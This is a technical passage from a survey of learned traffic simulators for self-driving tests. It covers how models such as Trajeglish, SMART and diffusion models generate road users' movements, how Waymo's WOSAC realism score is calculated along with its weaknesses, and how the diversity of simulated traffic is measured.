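Trajeglish puts the road users in an order. Each draw also depends on the tokens already drawn in the same step:

$$p(A_t\mid A_{<t},M)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p\!\left(a_t^n\mid A_{<t},\,a_t^{1},\dots,a_t^{n-1},\,M\right)$$

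Suppose two cars are waiting at a four-way stop. In the recordings, exactly one of them goes first, and each does so half the time. Both methods learn that each car goes with probability one half, but they combine these probabilities differently:

| Outcome | Recordings | Drawn at once | Drawn in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first car goes | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Only the second car goes | 50% | 25% | 50% |
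| Both go | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Both wait | 0% | 25% | 0% |

More training can't fix the middle column, because independent draws can't reach a loss below 1.39 here, or 0.69 for each car. If the cars choose in turn, the first car's choice determines the second's, so the lowest total loss is 0.69.

With short steps, the problem is much smaller than the table suggests, because a single token does not take a car across the junction. A car pulling away at 2 metres per second squared moves 25 centimetres in half a second. If both cars start together, each car's next token depends on the other having started, so either can brake.

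Short steps also make it less likely that both cars start at once. Suppose each car would wait two seconds on average, and each stays put once the other has moved. If $p$ is the chance that a car starts in any one step, the chance that both eventually start in the same step is

$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

The cars start together 14% of the time with half-second steps ($p = 0.25$) and 2.6% of the time with tenth-of-a-second steps ($p = 0.05$). Real drivers also sometimes start together at a four-way stop.

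Philion and colleagues measured how much Trajeglish's prediction of a road user's next movement improves when the model is given the movements chosen for others in the same step. This information helped most when the model had only one starting position for each road user. It helped much less once the model had more than four steps (0.4 seconds) of history, and WOSAC provides 1.1 seconds. The likely reason is that a few steps of movement usually show who is going and who is yielding.

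Even with longer histories, simulated vehicles still collided less often when they chose in turn. Philion and colleagues used steps of a tenth of a second. Drivers can influence each other more over a longer step, so the assumption that they choose independently within a step is less safe for SMART's half-second steps, and even less safe for BehaviorGPT's one-second patches.

Choosing in turn is particularly useful when the model controls one road user and the rest replay their logs. In that experiment, the simulated road user collided much less often when it chose last, but did no better than a model with independent draws when it chose first. Part of the improvement comes from leaked information, because the replayed drivers were reacting to the real road user and their movements contain clues about what it did.

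The order is arbitrary. At the four-way stop, the model chooses a move for whichever car is listed first, then chooses a move for the other car that fits with it. Philion and colleagues shuffle the order during training. In WOSAC they always put the tested vehicle first, as the rules require.

Choosing in turn is also slow. In a full eight-second scene, Trajeglish draws all 10,240 tokens one after another. Drawing the tokens within each time step independently takes only 80 rounds, or 16 with half-second tokens. Most later models, including those in Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) and in *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026), draw independently, with a small loss of coordination.

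### When the tested vehicle does something unexpected

A motion forecaster usually predicts road users' entire future paths at once, in open loop, without updating them as the scene changes. Simulated road users that follow these paths would therefore keep going even if the tested vehicle stopped in front of them. The obvious remedy is to rerun the forecaster whenever the scene changes.

*Multiverse Transformer* (Wang, Zhao and Yi, 2023) won the first WOSAC with a model that predicts one second of movement, carries out the first tenth of a second, discards the rest and predicts again. The model predicts 64 possible paths for each road user. Picking a random path at every step can produce jerky or drifting movement, so the model picks at random only at intervals and otherwise takes the most likely path.

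Diffusion models instead start with random numbers for the positions of all road users at all future times, and gradually remove the noise over many passes through a network. Because they refine the whole scene together, they can determine who goes first at a four-way stop without drawing each road user's move independently. But the plan includes the tested vehicle. If that vehicle's software does something else, the other road users still follow a plan made for a different situation.

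Liu, Niedoba and colleagues (2025), in *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation*, measured how much this matters. In 1,440 recorded scenes, they made one road user slow down so that it covered only half its logged path in four seconds, while diffusion models controlled everyone else. They ran each scene three times and counted collisions with the slowing road user. In a separate test without the forced slowdown, they measured how close the best of the models' forecasts came to the recording.

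| How the model plans | Collisions | Distance from recording (m) | Computing time for 4 seconds of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole future, once | 5.2% | 0.39 | 4 s |
| One second ahead, redone every 0.1 s | 1.4% | 0.69 | 41 s |
| Next 0.1 s only | 1.6% | 0.70 | 41 s |
| Rolling plan, half a second ahead | 1.9% | 0.67 | 20 s |
| Rolling plan, one second ahead | 2.4% | 0.65 | 12 s |

The model that planned once stayed closest to the recordings when nobody interfered, but had about three times as many collisions as the models that kept updating. The differences among the three lowest collision rates are small enough to be due to chance. As a compromise, the model with a rolling plan finishes the next movement at each step and leaves the later ones partly noisy, so it can reuse them but still revise them. A longer plan saves time but is slower to adapt.

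In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of model in cases where the tested vehicle departs from the log. All the models in the table updated their predictions twice a second. MTR is a one-shot forecaster, while CTG and VBD are diffusion models.

| Model | At-fault collisions with tested vehicle, per scene | Time off the road | Impossible steering | Impossible acceleration |
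|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.146 | 2.67% | 14.3% | 0.6% |
| CTG | 0.620 | 2.95% | 7.1% | 10.9% |
| VBD | 0.228 | 1.03% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.68% | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.61% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

The forecaster avoided the tested vehicle almost as well as the token models did, so a model can produce traffic that reacts without generating tokens. But it left the road about four times as often as SMART, and more of its road users came dangerously close to the tested vehicle (0.58 per scene, versus 0.40 for SMART). SMART's weakness is impossible accelerations, probably caused by the jumps between its tokens, and TrajTok's longer list of tokens removes about two-thirds of them. The table does not show that diffusion models must react badly, because each row describes only one model and CTG is an early diffusion model.

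In a live test, engineers can't give a one-shot model the tested vehicle's path in advance, because nobody knows it yet. Seff and colleagues describe a subtler problem with specifying the path. In recordings, a car often brakes because the car ahead has braked. A model that predicts all times at once can learn that the two cars brake together without learning which one causes the other to brake. If engineers then specify that the tested vehicle will brake, the model may make the car *ahead* of it brake too.

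Models that generate one step at a time avoid this error, because a movement can affect only what comes later. They can still learn false links between road users' movements. If two drivers both brake for an obstacle missing from the log, the model may treat the second driver's braking as a reaction to the first's.

Some newer diffusion models give each part of the future its own level of noise, so they can hold fixed what has already happened and revise the rest. *nuPlan-R* builds its traffic on one such model, Nexus. The ability to revise a plan does not guarantee good reactions, though. *AutoWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing traffic model, compared the two using a separate rule-based planner to drive the tested vehicle. That vehicle's collision rate with other road users was 34.5% in Nexus traffic and 10.5% in AutoWorld traffic.

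### How fast it runs

Each new step adds one token per road user, and SMART can reuse what it has already computed for the earlier ones. By the last step of an eight-second simulation, each road user already has 17 tokens, but the network has to process only the newest. Relative position encoding makes this possible because the distance between two past events does not change. A model that describes everything from a road user's current position has to recompute its description whenever that position changes.

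For $N_A$ road users, $N_T$ past steps and $N_R$ road pieces, Wu and colleagues give the cost of a step as

$$O(N_AN_T)+O(N_AN_R)+O(N_A^2)$$

The three terms correspond to attention to the past, the road and other road users. Limiting attention to within 50 metres reduces the last two.

Trajeglish also stores earlier results, but it must discard them whenever it sorts road users into new groups of 24. Philion and colleagues therefore regrouped only every 2.4 seconds, although some members of a group might have moved apart by then.

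Wu and colleagues report that SMART takes 5 to 20 milliseconds per step, averaging less than 10. Their appendix lists slower averages, measured on V100 graphics processors: 17.2 milliseconds for the version they entered in WOSAC, 10.3 for the smallest version and 46.6 for the largest. Even the slowest average is less than a tenth of the half second that each step simulates.

Generating eight seconds of traffic takes about 0.28 seconds at 17.2 milliseconds per step, not counting the driving software's own computing time. WOSAC requires 32 rollouts for each of the 44,920 scenes in its test set, or about 23 million steps. Running them one after another would take about 110 hours, so entrants process many scenes at once.

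## Scoring realism against recorded driving

WOSAC's realism score uses 32 rollouts of each scene to estimate how probable the recorded behaviour is. Montali and colleagues chose this approach because simpler measures can reward unrealistic traffic and penalise realistic traffic.

### Why simpler measures fall short

Before WOSAC, researchers did not agree on how to evaluate simulated traffic. Montali and colleagues list 13 earlier evaluations, ten of which reported a collision rate. But a model can bring its collision rate to zero by leaving every car parked. Another common measure, the average distance between simulated and recorded positions, penalises a car that takes a different but equally sensible route. Some researchers instead compared statistics for a whole dataset, such as the distribution of speeds. Montali and colleagues found such comparisons insensitive. A model can also match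 that distribution while putting the fast cars in the wrong scenes.

Ideally, Waymo would score each model by the probability it assigns to the complete recorded future, but many simulators can only draw samples and cannot compute that probability. It can't be estimated by counting matches among the 32 rollouts either, because a complete future consists of thousands of coordinates and no rollout will match all of them. Montali and colleagues therefore reduce each rollout to a few features, such as speed and distance to the nearest object, and estimate a probability for each feature separately.

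### From rollouts to a score

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute each feature for every scored road user at each of the 80 steps, both in the recording and in the 32 rollouts.
2. For each road user and feature, sort the 2,560 simulated values (32 × 80) into ranges. The share of values in each range serves as its probability.
3. At each step, look up the probability of the range that contains the recorded value.
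4. Average the logarithms of these probabilities over steps and road users, then undo the logarithm. This gives one likelihood per feature.
5. Take a weighted average over the features, then an ordinary average over all scenes.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write out the calculation with 20 ranges per feature. In slightly different notation, the likelihood of feature $j$ in scene $i$ and the final score are

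$$m_{ij}=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|V_i|}\sum_{(n,t)\in V_i}\log \hat p_{ijn}(x_{ijnt})\right),\qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}w_j\,m_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ijnt}$ is the recorded value for road user $n$ at step $t$, $\hat p_{ijn}$ is the histogram from the rollouts, $V_i$ is the set of road users and steps that count toward the score, $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $N$ is the number of scenes.

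Entrants must simulate every road user present at the start, but only a selected subset counts towards the score. Road users who appear later do not count. Scoring requires a recorded counterpart for each simulated road user, so it suits eight-second runs better than long ones in which road users enter and leave.

Suppose a recorded car waits for four seconds and then drives at 10 metres per second for four more (ignoring the time it takes to speed up). In the rollouts, the car stands still in 60% of all steps, drives at about 10 metres per second in 30%, and moves at other speeds in the remaining 10%. The recorded speed then has a probability of 0.6 in the first 40 steps and 0.3 in the last 40. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities and exponentiating the result gives their geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.6\times0.3}\approx0.42$.

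Very small probabilities lower a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. If the car never moved in any rollout, the ordinary average would still be about 0.5, but the geometric mean would be zero because the range around 10 metres per second would be empty. Montali and colleagues avoid zeros by adding 0.1 to the count in every range, a correction called Laplace smoothing, which gives the car a score of about 0.006.

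The histogram does not record when each speed occurred, so a simulated car that drives for four seconds and then stops matches the recording as well as one that waits and then drives. Montali and colleagues chose this design so that a model need not repeat a manoeuvre at exactly the same moment. As a side effect, even 32 copies of the recording score less than 1. In the example, the copies stand still half the time and drive the other half, so they score $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$.

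Rollouts that copy the recorded log get the highest possible score for any given set of scenes, apart from tiny effects of smoothing, because the average logarithm is highest when the histogram has the same proportions as the recording. A real simulator can't be expected to reach this score, because it has no access to the recorded future. If a driver is equally likely to wait or to go, a perfect model divides its rollouts between the two, which lowers its score whatever the driver did. Nobody knows how far below the maximum a perfect model would score.

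For collisions and departures from the road, the scoring code records only a yes or no for each road user in each rollout, depending on whether the event happened at any time. If a car collides in 2 of 32 rollouts but did not collide in the recording, the likelihood of the recorded outcome is 30/32, or 0.938 (30.1/32.2, or 0.935, with smoothing). If it did collide in the recording, the likelihood is 2/32, or 0.063 (0.065 with smoothing).

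### Ten features

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights in the 2025 version of the score, which is still in use. The last column gives the likelihoods for SMART-R1, the paper's own version of SMART with additional training.

| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.3867 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.4078 |
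| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.5215 |
| Change in turning speed | 0.05 | 0.6614 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.10 | 0.3917 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.9709 |
| Time to collision (vehicles only) | 0.10 | 0.8303 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.6820 |
| Off the road | 0.25 | 0.9554 |
| Running a red light (vehicles only) | 0.05 | 0.9817 |
| **Weighted total** | **1.00** | **0.7858** |

Time to collision is the number of seconds until a vehicle would hit the one it is following if both kept their speed. The first four features describe motion, the next three interaction with other road users, and the last three the map. In a 2025 revision, Waymo added the red-light feature and limited the time-to-collision feature to vehicles.

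Collisions and off-road events make up half the weight in the realism score. In 2023, Montali and colleagues gave each of them twice the weight of any other feature to promote safety. Each now has five times the weight of speed. Together they contribute 0.48 of SMART-R1's score of 0.7858.

SMART-R1's low scores for speed and acceleration don't show that it moves badly, because even the copied log scored only 0.330 on acceleration under the 2023 rules. A car that speeds up and slows down spreads its values over many ranges, which lowers the score. On changes in turning speed, the 2023 winning entry scored 0.481 and the copied log 0.489, so the entry had almost no room to improve on that measure.

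### An advantage for drivers who never crash

The calculation averages logarithms within a scene, but it averages the likelihoods themselves over scenes. This has an odd consequence for rare events. Suppose that 2% of recorded scenes contain a collision that nothing in the first second gives away, and that one road user counts in each scene. If a model's cars never collide, it has a likelihood of 1 in the 98% of scenes without a collision and 0 in the others. A perfectly calibrated model, whose cars collide in 2% of rollouts, has 0.98 and 0.02. Their average scores are

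$$\text{never collides: } 0.98\times1+0.02\times0=0.98$$

$$\text{calibrated: } 0.98\times0.98+0.02\times0.02\approx0.961$$

So the model with the wrong collision rate scores higher. Collisions count for a quarter of the overall score, so the two models' overall scores differ by about 0.005. That is slightly more than the gap between SMART-R1 (0.7858) and the original SMART (0.7814). Smoothing lowers both averages by about 0.003 and doesn't change the difference between them.

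This result is derived from the published formula, not measured on real entries. It depends on how the code counts collisions, which Cornelisse tested in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, using the scoring code in PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator. She started with 32 copies of the log, which scored 0.82, and inserted artificial collisions. One collision in every rollout lowered the score by 0.25 to 0.57, as the formula predicts. Many collisions in a single rollout barely changed the score, and the formula gives a drop of 0.25/32, or about 0.008, however many there are. The derivation also depends on the averaging over scenes, where it follows Montali and colleagues' equation.

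The advantage shrinks but does not vanish when several road users are scored in each scene. If four road users each have an independent 2% risk of an unforeseeable collision, then, ignoring smoothing, a model gets the highest expected score by making each collide about 0.6% of the time. Averaging logarithms over scenes as well would remove the bias, so with enough rollouts a model would score best by matching the true collision rate.

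Several teams in the 2023 contest removed collisions from their predictions. One entry, Collision Avoidance Detour, predicted the whole future again whenever it contained a crash. Another, MTR+++, searched for combinations of paths that did not conflict. Montali and colleagues objected that removing collisions after the fact can also delete crashes that the tested vehicle caused, making its software look safer than it is. The score gives entrants little reason to keep those crashes.

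### Scores from different years

Montali and colleagues' own table, which uses a single version of the score throughout, gives a feel for the scale:

| Entry | Score (2023 rules) |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.155 |
| Everyone keeps the same speed and heading | 0.287 |
| Wayformer, replanning ten times a second | 0.338 |
| Wayformer, replanning twice a second | 0.575 |
| MVTE, the winning entry | 0.645 |
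| Copied log | 0.722 |

Wayformer is a motion forecaster, and in both entries it generated 32 identical rollouts. MVTE is the version of Multiverse Transformer that picks one of three trained copies at random for each rollout.

Replanning more often lowered Wayformer's realism score by 0.237, even though it should help simulated road users react faster. Wayformer had learned only from recorded histories, so each new plan based on its own output was another chance for error. The score could hardly reflect the benefit of faster reactions, because no outside software was driving any of the cars.

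These numbers are not comparable with later ones. In December 2023, Waymo corrected the calculation of collisions and off-road events, which raised most scores; the table above already includes that correction. In March 2024, Waymo smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration, replaced the square-cornered boxes in the collision check with rounded capsules, fixed errors at overpasses and redrew the ranges of the histograms. The revision of 2025 followed. Together, these changes raised scores a great deal even where the simulated traffic stayed the same:

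| Entry | 2023 rules | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 0.287 | 0.3985 |
| MVTE | 0.645 | 0.7469 |
| Copied log | 0.722 | 0.8330 |

The later MVTE figure comes from Ahmadi and colleagues, and the other two come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026). MVTE's score rose by 0.10 without any improvement to the model, so comparing its original 0.645 with SMART-R1's 0.7858 would overestimate the progress since 2023 by a factor of more than three. Dividing each model's score by the ceiling, which is the copied log's score under similar rules, gives a fairer but still rough comparison. MVTE reached 89% of the ceiling in 2023, and SMART-R1 reached 94% in 2025.

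Even a single table can mix scores from different versions of the metric. Lu and colleagues list the diffusion model VBD at 0.7200 alongside scores from the 2025 leaderboard, while Ahmadi and colleagues list it at 0.7375. The two tables agree on VBD's motion and interaction scores to four decimal places and differ only on the map features, where Waymo added the red-light term in 2025, so the lower figure is probably a 2024 score. If so, Lu and colleagues' own model, which scored 0.7145 on the 2025 server, trails VBD by more than the gap shown in their table.

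*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator based on hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, compared with 0.7591 for SMART. The paper adds that SUMO is easier to interpret, needs less computing power and can simulate much larger areas, but the score doesn't measure these advantages.

### The top of the leaderboard

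Waymo says on its *Challenges* page that it is holding no formal contests in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open. Researchers can submit to the test set three times every 30 days, and Waymo keeps the recorded futures of the test scenes secret. Software checks the format of each entry, but Waymo's staff have had to judge from code and written reports whether the model ran in closed loop and kept the tested vehicle separate from the traffic.

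The next table gives published scores under the 2025 rules. CAT-K is SMART trained further on its own rollouts. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (Xiao, Feng and Yan, 2026) presents RosettaSim, which combines parts of SMART with a pretrained language model. CNeVA, Lu and colleagues' model, uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Its score comes from generating 128 candidates and selecting the best.

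| Model | 2025 score | Score if nobody runs a red light wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.7867 (calculated) |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.7861 |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.7856 |
| RLFTSim, 2025 version | 0.7844 | – |
| RLFTSim, 2026 version | – | 0.7867 |
| RosettaSim | 0.7833 | – |
| UniMM | 0.7829 | 0.7839 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.7824 |
| VBD (diffusion) | – | 0.7375 |
| CNeVA (flow matching) | 0.7145 | – |

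The last column is needed because Ahmadi and colleagues set the red-light score to a perfect 1 for every model, since older entries have none. Real scores on this feature are about 0.98, and its weight is 0.05, so the assumption adds about 0.001 to each total. That is more than RLFTSim's lead of 0.0006 over TrajTok in the same table. The order within the table is not much affected, because every model gains a similar amount, but RLFTSim's 0.7867 is not directly comparable with SMART-R1's official 0.7858. The same assumption raises SMART-R1 to 0.7867, level with RLFTSim.

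Differences this small mean little in practice. Ahmadi and colleagues estimate the standard error of a score on the full validation set at about 0.0003. Much of that error comes from some scenes being harder than others, and it partly cancels when two models are tested on the same scenes, so a difference of 0.0006 could still be real. But if only one road user were scored per scene, a single extra collision in one of the 32 rollouts, in one of every thirteen scenes, would produce the same difference.

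Gaps between families of models are much larger. VBD scores about 0.05 below the leading token models, and CNeVA about 0.07 below. Lu and colleagues trace most of their model's gap to collisions and off-road driving, and think that errors build up over the eight seconds because they did not train it in closed loop. The comparison therefore partly reflects training methods, and does not show that diffusion or flow matching must produce less realistic traffic.

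Training for SMART-R1 and RLFTSim also used the score itself as a reward, so the last few thousandths of their scores may come partly from quirks in how it is calculated. About 30% of SMART-R1's gain over SMART comes from the off-road feature alone. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that the top scores may be close together partly because of weaknesses in the score, and not only because the simulators are nearly as good as they can be.

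### Errors in the recordings

The recordings are also most doubtful on the off-road feature. Cornelisse drew 5,000 scenes at random from WOMD's training set and checked the recorded paths with the same tests the score applies to simulated ones. On average, 4.2% of the paths contained a collision and 16.3% contained an off-road event. She checked only the road users that Waymo marks as suitable for prediction, whose tracks are less noisy than the rest. Lu and colleagues found an off-road rate of about 17% in the logs they used for evaluation.

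WOMD contains ordinary driving, so Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. In dense traffic, for example, a bounding box that is slightly too large can overlap the next one. Off-road events have more possible explanations. Waymo limits the red-light and time-to-collision features to vehicles, but not the off-road feature. A pedestrian on the pavement would therefore correctly count as off-road, and a car parked in a driveway that the map leaves out might also count.

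To find out how much these events affect the score, Cornelisse created a hypothetical flawless driver that follows every recorded path exactly but has all its collision and off-road indicators set to "no". It scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time. An exact copy of the log scores about 0.82. She measured that score on scenes without any such events, but a copy matches the recorded indicators whether or not they are errors.

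The loss is so large because the calculation averages logarithms over road users. Suppose four road users are scored in a scene, and the log shows one of them leaving the road. The flawless driver matches the other three, but its likelihood for this one is only 0.1/32.2, or 0.003. An ordinary average over the four would be about 0.75, but averaging logarithms gives the geometric mean, which is 0.24. One doubtful track therefore removes three-quarters of the model's credit for that feature in the whole scene.

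Learned models lose much less. The flawless driver's drop of 0.10 means that its likelihoods for collisions and off-road events, each weighted 0.25, fell by a combined 0.4. SMART-R1 falls short of a perfect score on the two features by only 0.07 in total. The scenes were different, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. SMART-R1 must reproduce most of the events in the log, which it can only do if the map and the first second of movement make them predictable. It is much easier to predict that a car already outside the mapped road will stay there than to predict a momentary lapse of attention. Most of the events are therefore probably lasting quirks of the maps and tracks, or pedestrians who belong off the road, rather than driving mistakes.

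This also means that Cornelisse's worry about models learning to imitate errors applies only to errors they can predict, such as two parked cars whose boxes overlap from the start. Imitating those improves a model's score. When the errors are unpredictable, a model scores better by never colliding, as in the 2% example.

Cornelisse also objects to how the score treats time and severity. If a labelling error puts one brief collision into the log, a car that collides at every step of every rollout gets a better collision score than one that never collides. A light touch counts the same as a long series of crashes. Because the histograms ignore timing, a car that accelerates hard at the wrong moment can score as well as one that does so at the right moment. Since nothing smooths the boundaries between the histograms' ranges, the likelihood of a distance can jump when a tiny change moves it from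 a full range to an almost empty one. She did not measure how much these jumps affect the final scores.

### Resemblance and driving quality

The main reply to the flawless-driver experiment is that Waymo meant the score to measure how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, not how good the driving is, and a driver who never makes a mistake does not resemble real drivers. Cornelisse acknowledges that Waymo presents the benchmark this way, and says she is mainly interested in software that drives a car. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) gives resemblance as the reason for using WOSAC's score instead of nuPlan's measures, which mostly check whether a vehicle breaks rules or exceeds set limits.

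A model can score higher for realism than another and still drive less safely. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART with drivers that learned through self-play, meaning practice in traffic made up of copies of themselves. The self-play drivers scored 0.68 for realism without human data and 0.725 with a small amount of it. A version of SMART trained further on its own rollouts scored 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its journeys than the self-play drivers.

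That may be the right choice for testing a self-driving vehicle, which has to cope with careless people. But that reasoning applies only to mistakes that real drivers made. If Waymo's tracking software put a box in the wrong place, matching that box makes simulated traffic reproduce the software's error rather than anyone's behaviour on the road. The score is also not very good at keeping real carelessness in the simulation, because a model can raise its score by leaving out rare crashes that it cannot predict.

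Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and off-road driving as hard limits and measuring resemblance to recorded driving separately. This would suit someone evaluating driving software, but in simulated traffic a strict limit would exclude the distracted drivers that Montali and colleagues want to keep. A milder remedy is to publish collision, off-road and red-light rates next to the realism score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) does this for every moving road user, including those that WOSAC leaves out of the score.

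## Measuring diversity

Researchers use "diversity" for three properties of simulated traffic. One is whether a model produces different futures when it starts from the same scene several times. Another is whether drivers differ in style, with some staying cautious throughout a rollout and others staying pushy. The third is the range of scenes in a test, from car parks to motorway merges.

Rollouts can differ a great deal even if no driver has a consistent style, and this inconsistency would hardly affect the realism score, because the score pools speeds across steps and rollouts. For example, a driver who keeps to 8 metres per second in half the rollouts and 12 in the other half has the same speed histogram as one who spends four seconds at each speed in every rollout. Pei and colleagues show two SMART-R1 rollouts of one junction, a cautious one in which cars slow for a pedestrian and for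 each other, and a more aggressive one in which they hurry through. The two futures clearly differ, but two pictures can't show whether drivers keep their styles. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, the earlier simulator TrafficBots takes a more direct approach, giving each road user a fixed "personality" variable.

The range of scenes depends mostly on the starting situations, because the sampling method can't change the road layout. Montali and colleagues suggest adding synthetic starting situations and searching real recordings for more close calls. Most published measures of diversity concern the different futures simulated from one scene.

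### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Engineers can adjust a token model's probabilities before each draw. The temperature $T$ divides the scores $z_i$ that go into the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 favours the most probable tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, adds tokens from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a threshold $p$, and drops the rest.

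Suppose a car approaching a junction can make only four movements. The scores below come from a toy example in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents.

| Movement | Score | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=1.5$ | Top-k, $k=2$ | Nucleus, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 51.8% | 76.0% | 64.9% |
| Brake gently | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 24.1% | 24.0% | 20.6% |
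| Start to turn | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 19.1% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Swerve at the kerb | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns use a temperature of 1. Top-k removes both the turn and the swerve. Nucleus sampling keeps the turn because the probabilities of the first two movements add up to only 83.9%. *Decoding Decoded* (2024), a study of these settings in text generation, points out that nucleus sampling also adapts the number of tokens it keeps to the situation. If a parked car had a 95% probability of staying still, nucleus sampling would keep only that token, whereas top-k would still keep $k$ tokens.

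As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so all 32 rollouts are identical. That single future may not be typical. For example, a waiting driver with a 25% chance of setting off in each half-second would never move, because waiting is more likely at every step.

High temperatures cause the opposite problem, because a rollout contains many draws. If the probabilities in the table applied at each of the 16 half-second steps, the car would swerve at least once in 27% of rollouts at a temperature of 1, and in 56% at 1.5.

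SMART originally sampled from its five most probable tokens ($k = 5$). *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024), which introduced CAT-K, found that a high realism score needed a much larger $k$. Its leaderboard entry used 48 out of 2,048 tokens, with a temperature of 1 and no nucleus sampling. One likely reason is that many tokens in a fine vocabulary are near-duplicates, so the top five may all describe almost the same movement. The best $k$ may therefore depend on the vocabulary.

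### Distance to the closest rollout

The most common measure is minADE, the average distance between the log and the closest of $K$ rollouts. For a whole scene with $N$ road users and $T$ steps,

$$\text{minADE}=\min_{k\le K}\;\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert x^{(k)}_{n,t}-x_{n,t}\right\rVert$$

where $x_{n,t}$ is a recorded position and $x^{(k)}_{n,t}$ the corresponding position in rollout $k$. With one rollout, this is the ordinary average displacement error (ADE). *Symphony* (2022), a paper on learned traffic from Waymo researchers, used 16 rollouts and treated minADE as a measure of diversity, since a model can only keep it low across many scenes by covering the different things drivers do.

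However, minADE depends only on the best rollout. Suppose each of one model's 32 rollouts is 2 metres from the log on average. A second model sends 31 rollouts 10 metres off, into oncoming traffic, and gets one within half a metre. The second model's minADE is 0.5 metres, a quarter of the first model's, although its average error is 9.7 metres. If a share $q$ of rollouts comes close to the log, the chance that at least one of $K$ does is $1-(1-q)^K$. A model that gets close only 10% of the time will therefore do so at least once in 32 rollouts in 97% of scenes.

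The 2023 challenge results show that minADE is a poor guide to the average rollout. The winner, MVTE, had a minADE of 1.674 metres and an average error of 3.859 metres, while MTR+++ had 1.679 and 2.125 metres. MVTE's rollouts were much more spread out, and it also had the higher realism score (0.645, against 0.608). Spread alone was not enough for a high score, since Joint-MultiPath++ had an average error of 5.293 metres and scored 0.533. Montali and colleagues found that entries with a lower minADE tended to be more realistic, but they found no such trend for average error.

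### Distances between distributions

Some measures of diversity leave out the recording and compare rollouts only with each other. *BITS* (2022), a paper on simulating traffic with separate networks for choosing goals and reaching them, turns each rollout into a map of how much time road users spend in each place. It then calculates the Wasserstein distance between every pair of maps and takes the average:

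$$\text{diversity}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}W(\rho_i,\rho_j)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the map from rollout $i$ and $n$ is the number of rollouts. The Wasserstein distance $W$ between two maps is the least average distance that the contents of one must move to match the other. If the only car in a scene parks 5 metres further along in the second rollout than in the first, and nothing else differs, the parked part of the map has to move 5 metres.

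A car scores as highly on this measure for driving across a pavement as for turning into a side street. Suo and colleagues warn of the same weakness in their own measure for TrafficSim, the "map-aware average self distance", on which a model can score well by generating varied but unrealistic traffic. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) reports a similar measure, "final displacement diversity", where a higher value means more variation, but it also reports collision and off-road rates, which would reveal variation that came from vehicles colliding or leaving the road.

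The same distances can measure resemblance if one side of the comparison is the log. *BITS* also computes Wasserstein distances between simulated and recorded speeds, where smaller is better. *Symphony* compares the curvature of simulated and recorded routes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

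The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of recorded behavior $P$ and simulated behavior $Q$ is $\frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M)$, where $M=\frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ and $\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)=\sum_i P_i\log_2(P_i/M_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 30% of recorded cars turn and no simulated car does, it is 0.17. The measure detects a model that never turns but, like other comparisons over a whole dataset, it misses turns at the wrong junctions.

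### What likelihood rewards

The realism score compares all 32 rollouts with the log, so it penalises both missing behaviour and excessive spread, though not equally. Suppose that a scene has four similar cars, only one of which turns in the log, and that the score considers only whether each car turns. A model in which each car turns in 25% of rollouts, the correct share, gets a geometric mean likelihood of 0.57. This falls only to 0.50 if each car turns in half of the rollouts, but to 0.31 if each turns in 1% of them.

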